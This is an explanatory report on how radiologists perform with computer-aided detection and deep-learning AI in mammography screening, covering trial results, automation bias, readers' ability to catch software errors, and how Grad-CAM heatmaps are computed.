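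That figure fits an earlier experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*. CAD put an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 73 of the 89 normal cases. The 19 radiologists found more of the cancers with CAD (42% of readings, up from 32%), but they also recalled more of the women without cancer (24%, up from 17%). At least part of the gain probably came from the radiologists being more willing to recall women.

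Radiologists can't act on marks so freely in routine screening. A radiologist who acted on 1% of the false marks would recall as many as 20 to 40 more women per 1,000 to find one more cancer. Radiologists therefore have to dismiss nearly every mark, and they may come to dismiss correct ones too.

In *Clinically Missed Cancer*, Robert Nishikawa and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment on cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. When CAD correctly marked a cancer, the readers dismissed the mark about 70% of the time. This habit, called disuse, is the opposite of automation bias. It is understandable, because well under 1% of CAD's marks would be correct even if it marked every cancer in both views.

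A radiologist can dismiss the marks CAD makes and also be reassured when it makes none. The radiologist then still misses cancers that CAD marked, and overlooks some unmarked ones that they would have found without it. Registry studies cannot show how often this happened, but it would explain why software that marked so many cancers in the laboratory made so little difference in practice.

### Deep-learning AI in Sweden and Germany

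Newer software makes far fewer false marks. CAD made 1.59 per examination in a British study, while a deep-learning system from Google made 0.12 when British researchers tested it in 2026.

The strongest evidence on how radiologists perform with such software comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that Transpara 1.7.0, an earlier version than the one used in the Dutch eye-tracking experiment, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, in the worklist and on the monitor. At scores of 8 and above, the software also marked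 suspicious areas, but radiologists saw those marks only after turning them on at the end of the reading.

One radiologist read each examination with a score of up to 9, and two read each examination with a score of 10. The radiologists were told to recall women whose examinations scored in the highest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women), 29% more than the 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The two groups had almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765), although the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

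*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the next two years. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did. They did not show that AI lowered the rate, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

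Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, but fewer interval cancers account for only a small part of it. The calculation divides the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers:

- with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. Allowing for chance, most of the other 65 cancers would presumably have come to light at the next screening or later, or not at all. Finding such a cancer early may well help the woman, but it doesn't prevent an interval cancer.

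The trial compared two complete ways of organizing screening, so its results can't separate the marks' contribution to the gain from that of the scores or the recall instruction. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they meant to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They intended low scores to make radiologists less inclined to recall a woman and high scores to make them more inclined.

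Lång and colleagues conclude that this bias did not seem to do harm, because false alarms did not increase. That is reassuring about errors of commission, but errors of omission, such as passing over a cancer with a low AI score, would show up among the interval cancers. Some of these errors could still have occurred, though the later results suggest that they did not outweigh the benefits of AI.

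The radiologists didn't follow the AI blindly. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with the highest scores. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the AI group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers may have come to trust the AI more during the trial, as they learned which recalled women had cancer. Radiologists can learn from such feedback that the warnings are often right, but when a low score was wrong, they find out too late, if at all.

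Radiologists found 29% more cancers overall in the AI group than in the control group, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 versus 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference in lobular cancers could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite earlier evidence against the idea that these cancers get low AI scores. But it could also occur if the software tended to miss lobular cancers, and the overall gain would hide that problem.

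*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software, Vara MG, tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, and radiologists using the viewer saw this tag in the worklist before they opened the images. For the most suspicious examinations, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider, but only if the radiologist had already judged the examination to be normal.

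With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The detection figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment; the raw rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it. Some radiologists preferred to use the AI viewer for examinations the AI had tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with weights based on who read each examination and what the AI had predicted. The result held up under several alternative analyses, but it is less secure than one from a randomized comparison.

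The alerts were much more likely than CAD marks to lead to an additional cancer diagnosis. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. Of these women, 204 turned out to have cancer, or about one for every 11 alerts. Even on the optimistic estimate, CAD would find one additional cancer for every few thousand marks. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the alerts. That may overstate the benefit slightly, since the other reader might have flagged some of the women anyway.

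Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of the women in these cases may also have had cancer, but the number was unknown when the paper appeared, and Eisemann and colleagues planned to determine it after two to three years of follow-up. Until then, each rejected alert could be a false alarm that the radiologists caught or a correct warning that they wrongly dismissed.

As with CAD, many of the additional cancers were in situ. The in situ detection rate in PRAIM rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for more than half of the overall increase. In MASAI the share was smaller, 23 of the 76 additional cancers. Some in situ cancers would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate somewhat overstates the benefit to patients.

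### When arbiters overrule the AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, looked directly at what happens when people review the AI's recall decisions. They took the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, kept the first reader's original decision, made without AI, and replaced the second human reader with the Google system. One centre sent every disagreement to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, made the arbitration decisions for the study.

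The arbiters looked at the current mammograms and any earlier ones before seeing anyone else's opinion. Then they saw the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. The boxes came without scores or reasons.

After arbitration, the AI arrangement performed about as well as two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. Sensitivity was low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. The AI arrangement needed 46% fewer initial readings but 53% more arbitrations.

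Arbiters caught most of the AI's false alarms, clearing 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom the AI had flagged. They also overruled it in 93 women who did have cancer. For comparison with the 93, the next table gives an estimate of how many cancers the AI flagged in total, based on Warren and colleagues' percentages.

| | Women flagged by the AI | Overruled at arbitration | Share overruled |
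|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |
| Cancer found at this screening | about 330 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval cancer | about 37 | 28 | about 76% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | about 68 | 52 | about 76% |

Arbiters almost always kept the recall when the original readers had found the cancer at the time. When the cancer was found only later, they overruled the AI about as often as they did for women without cancer, so they apparently couldn't tell these early cancers from false alarms. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader between them had flagged about a third of the cancers found later, compared with about one in seven for two human readers. After arbitration, both shares were below 10%, and the AI pairing had lost most of its advantage.

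The arbiters overruled a correct AI in roughly half of the 93 cases, if the AI counts as correct only when it marks the right place. Warren and colleagues knew the exact location of the cancer in 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the AI had not boxed the cancer, so the arbiters were right to reject what it showed them. The AI had boxed only the cancer in 24 women, and the cancer along with other areas in another 20. In the remaining four, it had found one cancer but not another.

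Earlier mammograms may explain some of those decisions. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with AI. The arbiters often said the earlier images had changed their decision. A spot that has looked the same for three years is less worrying, and the arbiters knew the AI didn't use earlier images. Warren and colleagues also suspect that readers couldn't see why the AI suggested a recall, and they recommend showing the type of lesion and a confidence score for each box. They didn't test whether this would help arbiters keep the correct recalls without also keeping more false ones.

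### Cancers that the AI classed as normal

Arbitration can correct a false alarm because the AI's recall brings the case to someone's attention. When the AI misses a cancer, a radiologist has to become suspicious without its help. Routine screening offers few chances to study this, as shown by Lång and colleagues' breakdown, by AI score, of the cancers found in the first 39,996 women in MASAI's AI group.

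| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (no marks) | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, below the top 1% | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| Top 1% | 490 | 136 | 4 |

Screening found cancer in six women whose images the AI had scored as low risk. Radiologists may not have spotted all six cancers on the images, because women's own reports of symptoms, such as a lump, led to about a quarter of the recalls at scores below 10. Calculating the radiologists' catch rate would also require the number of low-scoring cancers they missed, and judging that rate would require a comparison with radiologists working without AI.

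PRAIM comes closer to providing such a baseline. The software assessed every examination, including those in the control group, where readers submitted their reports without the AI viewer, so examinations that the AI classed as normal can be compared between the two groups.

| Examinations the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
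| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found 45% fewer cancers per examination than radiologists in the other group. If the AI missed cancers equally often in both groups, the catch rate was also 45% lower. Automation bias may be one reason. With the AI viewer, radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may exploit automation bias to reduce unnecessary recalls.

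This comparison warrants caution. It rests on only 45 cancers, and a difference of this size could just about be chance. If the tags had made radiologists complacent, one might expect fewer recalls in the AI group, but recalls were no rarer there. The groups were also not randomly assigned. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged examination may have switched to a standard viewer with better zoom tools, which could have moved that woman, and her cancer, into the control group. Some radiologists in the control group had probably also seen the tag in the worklist before they switched.

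Even if the fall is real, it would hardly affect the overall result. If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers in the tagged examinations at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. That loss of 16 is small compared with the 204 cancers found because of the alerts. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, and none of the cancers in them had been found, cancer detection would still have increased by 16.7% instead of 17.6%.

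A higher detection rate is therefore good evidence that the software benefits women as a group, but almost no evidence that radiologists notice when it misses a cancer.

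## How often do reviewers notice that the machine is wrong?

When mammography software misses a cancer, readers who use it seem to catch the error between a third and just over half of the time, based on two experiments, one with computer-aided detection (CAD) and one with deep-learning AI. Readers without the software found 54% to 71% of the same cancers. But in both experiments, readers with the software dismissed its false alarms at least as often as readers without it. Both experiments included far more machine errors than a screening service would see, so the gap between readers with and without the software is more informative than the catch rates.

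### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

In the British CAD trial, 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) each read 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the cases were cancers, and CAD failed to mark the right place in only about 15 of them. That was too few to estimate how readers behave when CAD fails, so Alberdi and colleagues included 20 cancers that CAD had missed in the 60 cases for their 2004 experiment.

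The gap between readers with CAD and those without it (52% against 68% of the cancers) was widest for cancers on mammograms with no marks at all.

| Type of case | Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
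| Normal, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Six senior readers went through these cancers again, knowing where each one was, to check whether they could be seen, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible. Excluding those six cancers, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the cancers on unmarked mammograms, compared with 54% for readers without it. Where the marks were in the wrong place, the figures were 55% and 67%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the first is based on five cancers and the second on nine, so different cancers might have given quite different gaps.

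The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may also have differed from the start. Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers (81% against 90%, not a significant difference), which wrong output can't explain. If those nine points reflect a general reluctance to recall in the CAD group, they would account for most of the 12-point gap on wrongly marked cancers but less than half of the 21-point gap on unmarked ones. The readers' qualifications don't suggest an obvious reason for such reluctance, since 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

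Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have searched less thoroughly once they saw no marks, or they may have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance about something they had already noticed.

The British trial contains some evidence that CAD reassured readers. They could choose a firm recall, a probable recall, a probable "no recall" or a firm "no recall". When they were unsure about a normal case without CAD, they tended to move closer to "no recall" with it. The researchers found no such systematic shift for the cancers as a group, but a reader who is reassured about ambiguous normal cases could easily be reassured about an ambiguous cancer too.

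The trial also gives a better-controlled estimate of the harm, because each reader saw every case with and without CAD. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) used the trial's paper reports to record how readers had judged each cancerous feature. With CAD, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to note a feature that CAD had not marked correctly, and 3.7 points less likely to call it suspicious. When CAD had marked a feature correctly, they were 1.6 points more likely to note it and 2.0 points more likely to call it suspicious.

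These effects are much smaller than the 21 points in the 2004 experiment. The way of counting may explain part of the difference. The analysis covered 45 cancer cases with 82 cancerous features, so CAD could leave one feature unmarked and still mark another in the same woman. Even so, the better-designed comparison gives the smaller effect, and 21 points is probably too high an estimate for ordinary use of CAD.

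As further support, Alberdi and colleagues cite Taplin's 2006 experiment on visible masses that CAD had left unmarked. When radiologists failed to report these masses, it was not because the cancers were impossible to find.

### Strong readers and experienced readers

CAD did not affect all 50 readers in the British trial in the same way. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, scored each reader's unaided performance with a standard measure of how well someone separates cancers from normal cases:

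ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They used regression models to estimate how CAD changed the chance of a correct recall for each combination of reader ability and cancer difficulty.

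With CAD, the 44 weaker readers gained 1.6 points on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six strongest readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 hardest (3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, the strongest readers had recalled about 40% of those hardest cancers. CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 hardest. The best readers may have the most to lose from depending on CAD because they can find cancers that it misses.

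The data only weakly support that interpretation. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cut-offs for ability and difficulty after looking at the results. Six readers and 15 cancers also make only about 90 readings, so the loss amounts to about 13 of them. The six were classed as the strongest readers based on their scores in the session without CAD, and people picked for an unusually good score tend to do worse the next time. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because the ability score was only weakly related to sensitivity.

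Another difficulty is that the effect was not significant among the wrongly marked cancers alone. The largest estimated losses for strong readers were on cancers that CAD had marked correctly. When Alberdi and colleagues analyzed individual features in 2008, the most effective 10% to 20% of readers again did worse on correctly marked features of moderate difficulty. The researchers suggest that these readers had seen so many false marks that a mark on a borderline spot made them less suspicious of it. If so, the strongest readers did worse partly because they dismissed correct marks, which is a different failure from missing cancers that CAD had overlooked.

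Experience, as opposed to measured skill, gave some protection against wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The researchers made up BI-RADS categories and presented them as an AI's suggestions. The 27 radiologists first read 10 mammograms with correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system, and then read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the full results.

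| Radiologists | Correct category, right suggestion | Correct category, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, though the figure for the very experienced group comes from five people and about 60 readings. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct.

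The right-hand column shows what this report calls catch rates, and they are low. It is less clear how much the suggestions contributed to the failures, because the published comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, with no unaided reading of the same mammograms. Right suggestions presumably raised accuracy, so unaided accuracy was probably below 80%. The gap of about 60 percentage points for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The study also counted any wrong category as an error, including some that wouldn't change what happens to the patient.

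According to the figure captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the software showed the radiologists a heatmap besides the suggested category, though the heatmap could be switched off. Reviewers can therefore have low catch rates even when a heatmap accompanies the advice. The experiment can't show whether the heatmap helped or hurt, unlike the Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, which compared readers' decisions before and after they got heatmaps.

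### When AI makes readers recall fewer women

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) used real AI output and reproduced more of the screening routine. The mammograms came from 758 women at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years of the screen. Three breast radiologists shared the reading, with two reading each examination and discussing it if either had flagged it. They did this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with the scores and marks from Lunit INSIGHT MMG.

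| After discussion | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Women without cancer not recalled (of 379) | 255 (67%) | 326 (86%) |

The radiologists recalled 39 women with cancer in the first round but not in the second, and 16 in the second but not in the first. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The AI's main effect was apparently to reduce recalls. Across all the examinations, one reader changed from positive to negative 66 times after seeing the AI output and from negative to positive only twice. For the other reader, the numbers were 102 and 4.

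Nearly all of the withdrawn recalls were cases that the radiologist had rated "probably benign". There were 161 of these, and 54 of the women had cancer, so about a third of the withdrawals were mistakes. Radiologists rarely withdrew a recall when they had rated a lesion as suspicious or had seen several signs of cancer. They were more likely to drop subtle findings, such as a slight distortion of the tissue or an asymmetry between the breasts, than specks of calcium.

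The researchers attribute much of this to the unusually high share of cancers among the cases, which makes radiologists quicker to recall women. In ordinary screening, the original radiologists had recalled 61% of these women with cancer and cleared 98% of those without, whereas the study's radiologists recalled 81% and cleared 67%. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so using it moved the study's radiologists part of the way back to their usual habits. As a result, they missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms.

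The paper distinguishes two kinds of automation bias. In one, the machine makes the reader more or less likely to recall women, so missed cancers fall as false alarms rise, or the reverse. In the other, the reader copies the machine's mistakes, and both missed cancers and false alarms increase. Only the second is plainly bad, since a screening service might accept missing some cancers it would otherwise catch in order to recall fewer healthy women.

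These results don't show how often readers catch the AI's errors, because they aren't divided into cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. They do suggest a second explanation for any experiment in which readers with a machine miss more cancers, which is that the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. In the 2004 CAD experiment, the group with CAD also recalled fewer women, both with and without cancer.

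### Ten readers and 14 missed cancers

The best recent measurement of catch rates comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a University of Nottingham study. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. They read the cases first without AI, then six weeks later with Lunit's software. The researchers chose many of the cases because the AI had got them wrong. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 normal cases.

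| Median reader | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: correctly recalled | 71% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Normal cases the AI marked: correctly not recalled | 21% | 39% | 0.004 |

These percentages mean that the typical reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers without AI and five or six with it. On the 14 normal cases, the typical reader was right three times without AI and five or six times with it.

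This loss is larger than in the 2004 CAD experiment, and the design is stronger in one respect, because the same people read the same cases both ways. Practice or memory of the images should have helped them in the second round, so neither is likely to explain why they found fewer cancers. But every reader did the rounds in the same order. If they had learned from the first round that they were recalling too many women, or were less eager the second time, recalls would have fallen for reasons unrelated to the AI. Fewer recalls would lower the figure for missed cancers and raise the one for normal cases, as happened here. The Stockholm experiment has the same weakness.

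Readers' results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly could help separate the explanations. If readers were generally reluctant to recall patients, their sensitivity should fall on those cancers too, but if they were following the AI, they should do at least as well on them as before.

The eye tracking showed only tiny changes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03), a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who nevertheless interpret the finding as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected.

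A change that small can't easily account for a 32-point drop in sensitivity, unless the fixation that readers skipped was often the one that would have landed on the cancer. It seems at least as likely that readers looked at the lesion much as before, wondered about it, and decided against recall because they were reassured that the AI hadn't marked it. The Dutch radiologists described earlier had looked at most of the cancers they missed, so a display can change the outcome without changing where people look. The number of fixations per second doesn't show whether a reader looked at the cancer, so we don't know which explanation is right.

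In a second gaze finding, the average length of a fixation fell very slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts differ on which errors this was linked to. AuntMinnie links it to the missed cancers. The conference abstract links it to the false alarms, as do Taib and colleagues in Hall's article, where they describe "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. AuntMinnie's version is therefore probably wrong.

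### Missed cancers do more harm than false alarms

Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should prioritize avoiding missed cancers, since human readers can dismiss false alarms. False alarms are probably easier to catch because a false mark directs the reader to a particular place, which a trained reader can examine and judge harmless. When the machine misses a cancer, no mark shows the reader where to look, and readers get far less practice with missed cancers than with false marks.

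But some of the apparent skill with false alarms in the Nottingham experiment may come from agreeing with the AI. The software marked any region that scored 10 or more out of 100, and the researchers counted a normal case with any such mark as a false alarm. AuntMinnie reproduces one of these cases, in which the three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out a region without AI, and only two did so with AI. Such low scores may have reassured readers who were worried about the images. The researchers counted those readers as catching an error, though they may have just accepted the AI's low scores.

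The unaided figure of 21% means that readers recalled about four out of five of these healthy women in the first round, so the images must have looked suspicious to people as well as to the software. Low scores on such images could reduce unnecessary recalls even if the software had technically raised a false alarm.

Other experiments show that false alarms can mislead readers. In their 2008 analysis of the British trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers were 12.3 points more likely to note a harmless feature if they could see a CAD mark on it, and 4.9 points more likely to call it suspicious. For correctly marked cancers, both increases were 2.8 points. All of these harmless features were on the mammograms of women who had cancer, so the analysis doesn't show how many healthy women would have been recalled because of false marks.

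Inexperienced readers seem most vulnerable. In Dratsch's experiment, they were significantly more likely than their colleagues to follow a suggested category that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar pattern in scans of brain arteries. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 cases, with and without AI. The next table compares that study's false alarms with those in the two mammography experiments.

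| False alarms that readers judged normal | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with CAD marks, 2004 | 87% | 92% |
| Mammograms with AI marks, 2026 | 21% | 39% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced readers | 63% | 23% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced readers | 60% | 47% |
| Brain scans, very experienced readers | 63% | 63% |

Each figure for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, but a fall from 19 to 7 is too large to ignore. The very experienced readers gave the same number of normal ratings with AI as without it. So the asymmetry probably holds for experienced screening readers, who have seen thousands of harmless spots, but it may disappear or reverse for beginners.

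No experiment here measures both kinds of error well enough to show exactly how large the asymmetry is. Even when researchers plant errors on purpose, one kind tends to be scarce. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) included eight false alarms but only four misses among its 90 chest X-rays. The Nottingham set has 14 of each, but a single shift toward fewer recalls could have produced both of its results.

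The advice to manufacturers also has a limit, because the usual way to make a given piece of software miss fewer cancers is to lower the threshold for a mark, which produces more false marks. CAD's makers accepted that tradeoff, and readers learned to dismiss correct marks along with the false ones. Taib and colleagues acknowledge that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

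### Is it reasonable to trust an unmarked mammogram?

Readers who rely on good software may be acting sensibly, even if they miss some cancers as a result. Alberdi and colleagues make this defence themselves, arguing that CAD marks so many normal mammograms that the absence of a mark can tell a reader more than a mark does. They also cite research on warning systems which suggests that relying on the absence of a warning can be worth the occasional failure. In their 2008 paper, they object to the word "complacency" and suggest that some dependence on the marks may be unavoidable.

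The accuracy of modern AI supports this defence less than it first appears to. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports a comparison in which 99.8% of the examinations that an AI classed as negative were free of cancer, against 99.9% for radiologists. But nearly all screened women are free of cancer. If 6 in 1,000 have it, someone who called every examination negative would be right 99.4% of the time. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, is a more useful comparison. It was 74.4% for the AI and 88.6% for the radiologists, so the AI missed more than twice as many cancers.

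A reader who has already noticed something needs to know how far a missing mark should lower their suspicion. By Bayes' rule:

odds of cancer afterwards = odds before × P(no mark | cancer) / P(no mark | harmless)

Povyakalo's figures for CAD give the numerator of that fraction. The denominator can't exceed 1, so the numerator alone sets the largest drop in suspicion that a missing mark could justify. Suppose a reader gives a lesion a 10% chance of being cancer.

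| | Easier cancers | Hardest cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that CAD did not mark correctly | 8 of 45 (18%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Reader's suspicion before | 10% | 10% |
| Lowest suspicion justified by a missing mark | 1.9% | 7.5% |

If the lesion would be easy to recognize as cancer, a missing mark could reasonably lower the reader's suspicion below 2%, the upper limit for "probably benign" on the BI-RADS scale. If it is the sort of cancer that most readers miss, suspicion should stay at 7.5% or above, and the woman still needs further tests. A lesion that leaves an expert undecided is more likely to be of the second sort, so the missing mark is weakest as evidence when an undecided reader would most like help. Fifteen hard cancers are too few for precise numbers, but the gap between 18% and 73% is wide. Newer AI misses fewer cancers overall, but the same reasoning applies if its misses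 are also concentrated among the hard ones.

The defence is stronger as an argument about averages. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students read X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision and heatmaps. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve their overall accuracy unless it was wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases. Students lost more when the AI was wrong, 9.6 points, but they would also gain overall from any AI that was right at least half of the time.

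Breast screening leaves less room for such gains, because radiologists already find most of the cancers. Suppose AI lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 points on the cancers it misses, as in the Nottingham experiment. If it misses 2.6% of cancers, as Transpara did in its manufacturer's tests, readers lose less than one point of overall sensitivity, and a gain of about one point on the other cancers makes up for it. If it misses 25.6%, like the AI in the Imaging Technology News report, they lose about eight points and need to gain 11 on the rest to make up for it. Radiologists in that comparison missed only 11.4% of all cancers without AI, and presumably a smaller share of those the AI could find, so a gain of 11 points would be almost impossible.

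This calculation may explain why some recent results seem to conflict. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane contrasts the Nottingham findings with a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He argues that the results differ because of who was reading alongside the algorithm. The choice of cases may matter just as much. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the Nottingham set, far more than a good system should miss in practice, so a reader can perform much worse with the AI on such a set and still benefit from the same software in daily work.

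To rely on the machine sensibly, readers also need to know roughly how often it is wrong. The 2004 experiment suggests that they may not notice even a large change in its error rate. All 20 readers with CAD had taken part in the British trial, where CAD failed to mark about a quarter of the cancers correctly. Nobody told them that in the new set it failed on two-thirds. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five said its marks had been more useful this time because there were fewer distracting ones.

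## What can a heatmap reveal about a model's error?

A heatmap can expose a false alarm when the colour falls on something irrelevant to cancer, such as a label on the film. It reveals much less about a missed cancer, because it shows what raised the model's score, and an overlooked cancer may have had no effect on the score. Some common methods also colour areas the model never used, so a sensible-looking heatmap can be misleading.

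### How Grad-CAM works

Most heatmaps in mammography research come from gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) or one of its variants. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-reading model.

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to more complex ones such as parts of objects. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the final feature maps had only 14 by 14 cells. The network combines the final feature maps into a score for each possible answer, such as "cancer".

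Grad-CAM works backwards from that score:

1. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast the cancer score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients across each feature map to get the map's weight. The weight is positive if the pattern generally counts towards cancer and negative if it counts against.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, and add the results cell by cell.
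4. Replace negative totals with zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and colour it.

In symbols, *y* is the cancer score, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the number in cell (*i*, *j*) of feature map *k*, *Z* is the number of cells, and *α*ₖ is the map's weight:

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because the cells with those values probably belong to some other answer. Without this step, the heatmaps were worse at locating objects.

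Suppose a network has two feature maps with four cells each. The first responds to bright spots and the second to fatty tissue.

| Invented numbers | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spots: value | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bright spots: gradient (average 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatty tissue: value | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fatty tissue: gradient (average −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
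| Weighted sum | 4 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| **Grad-CAM heatmap** | **4** | **0** | **0** | **4** |
| Actual contribution to the score | 16 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

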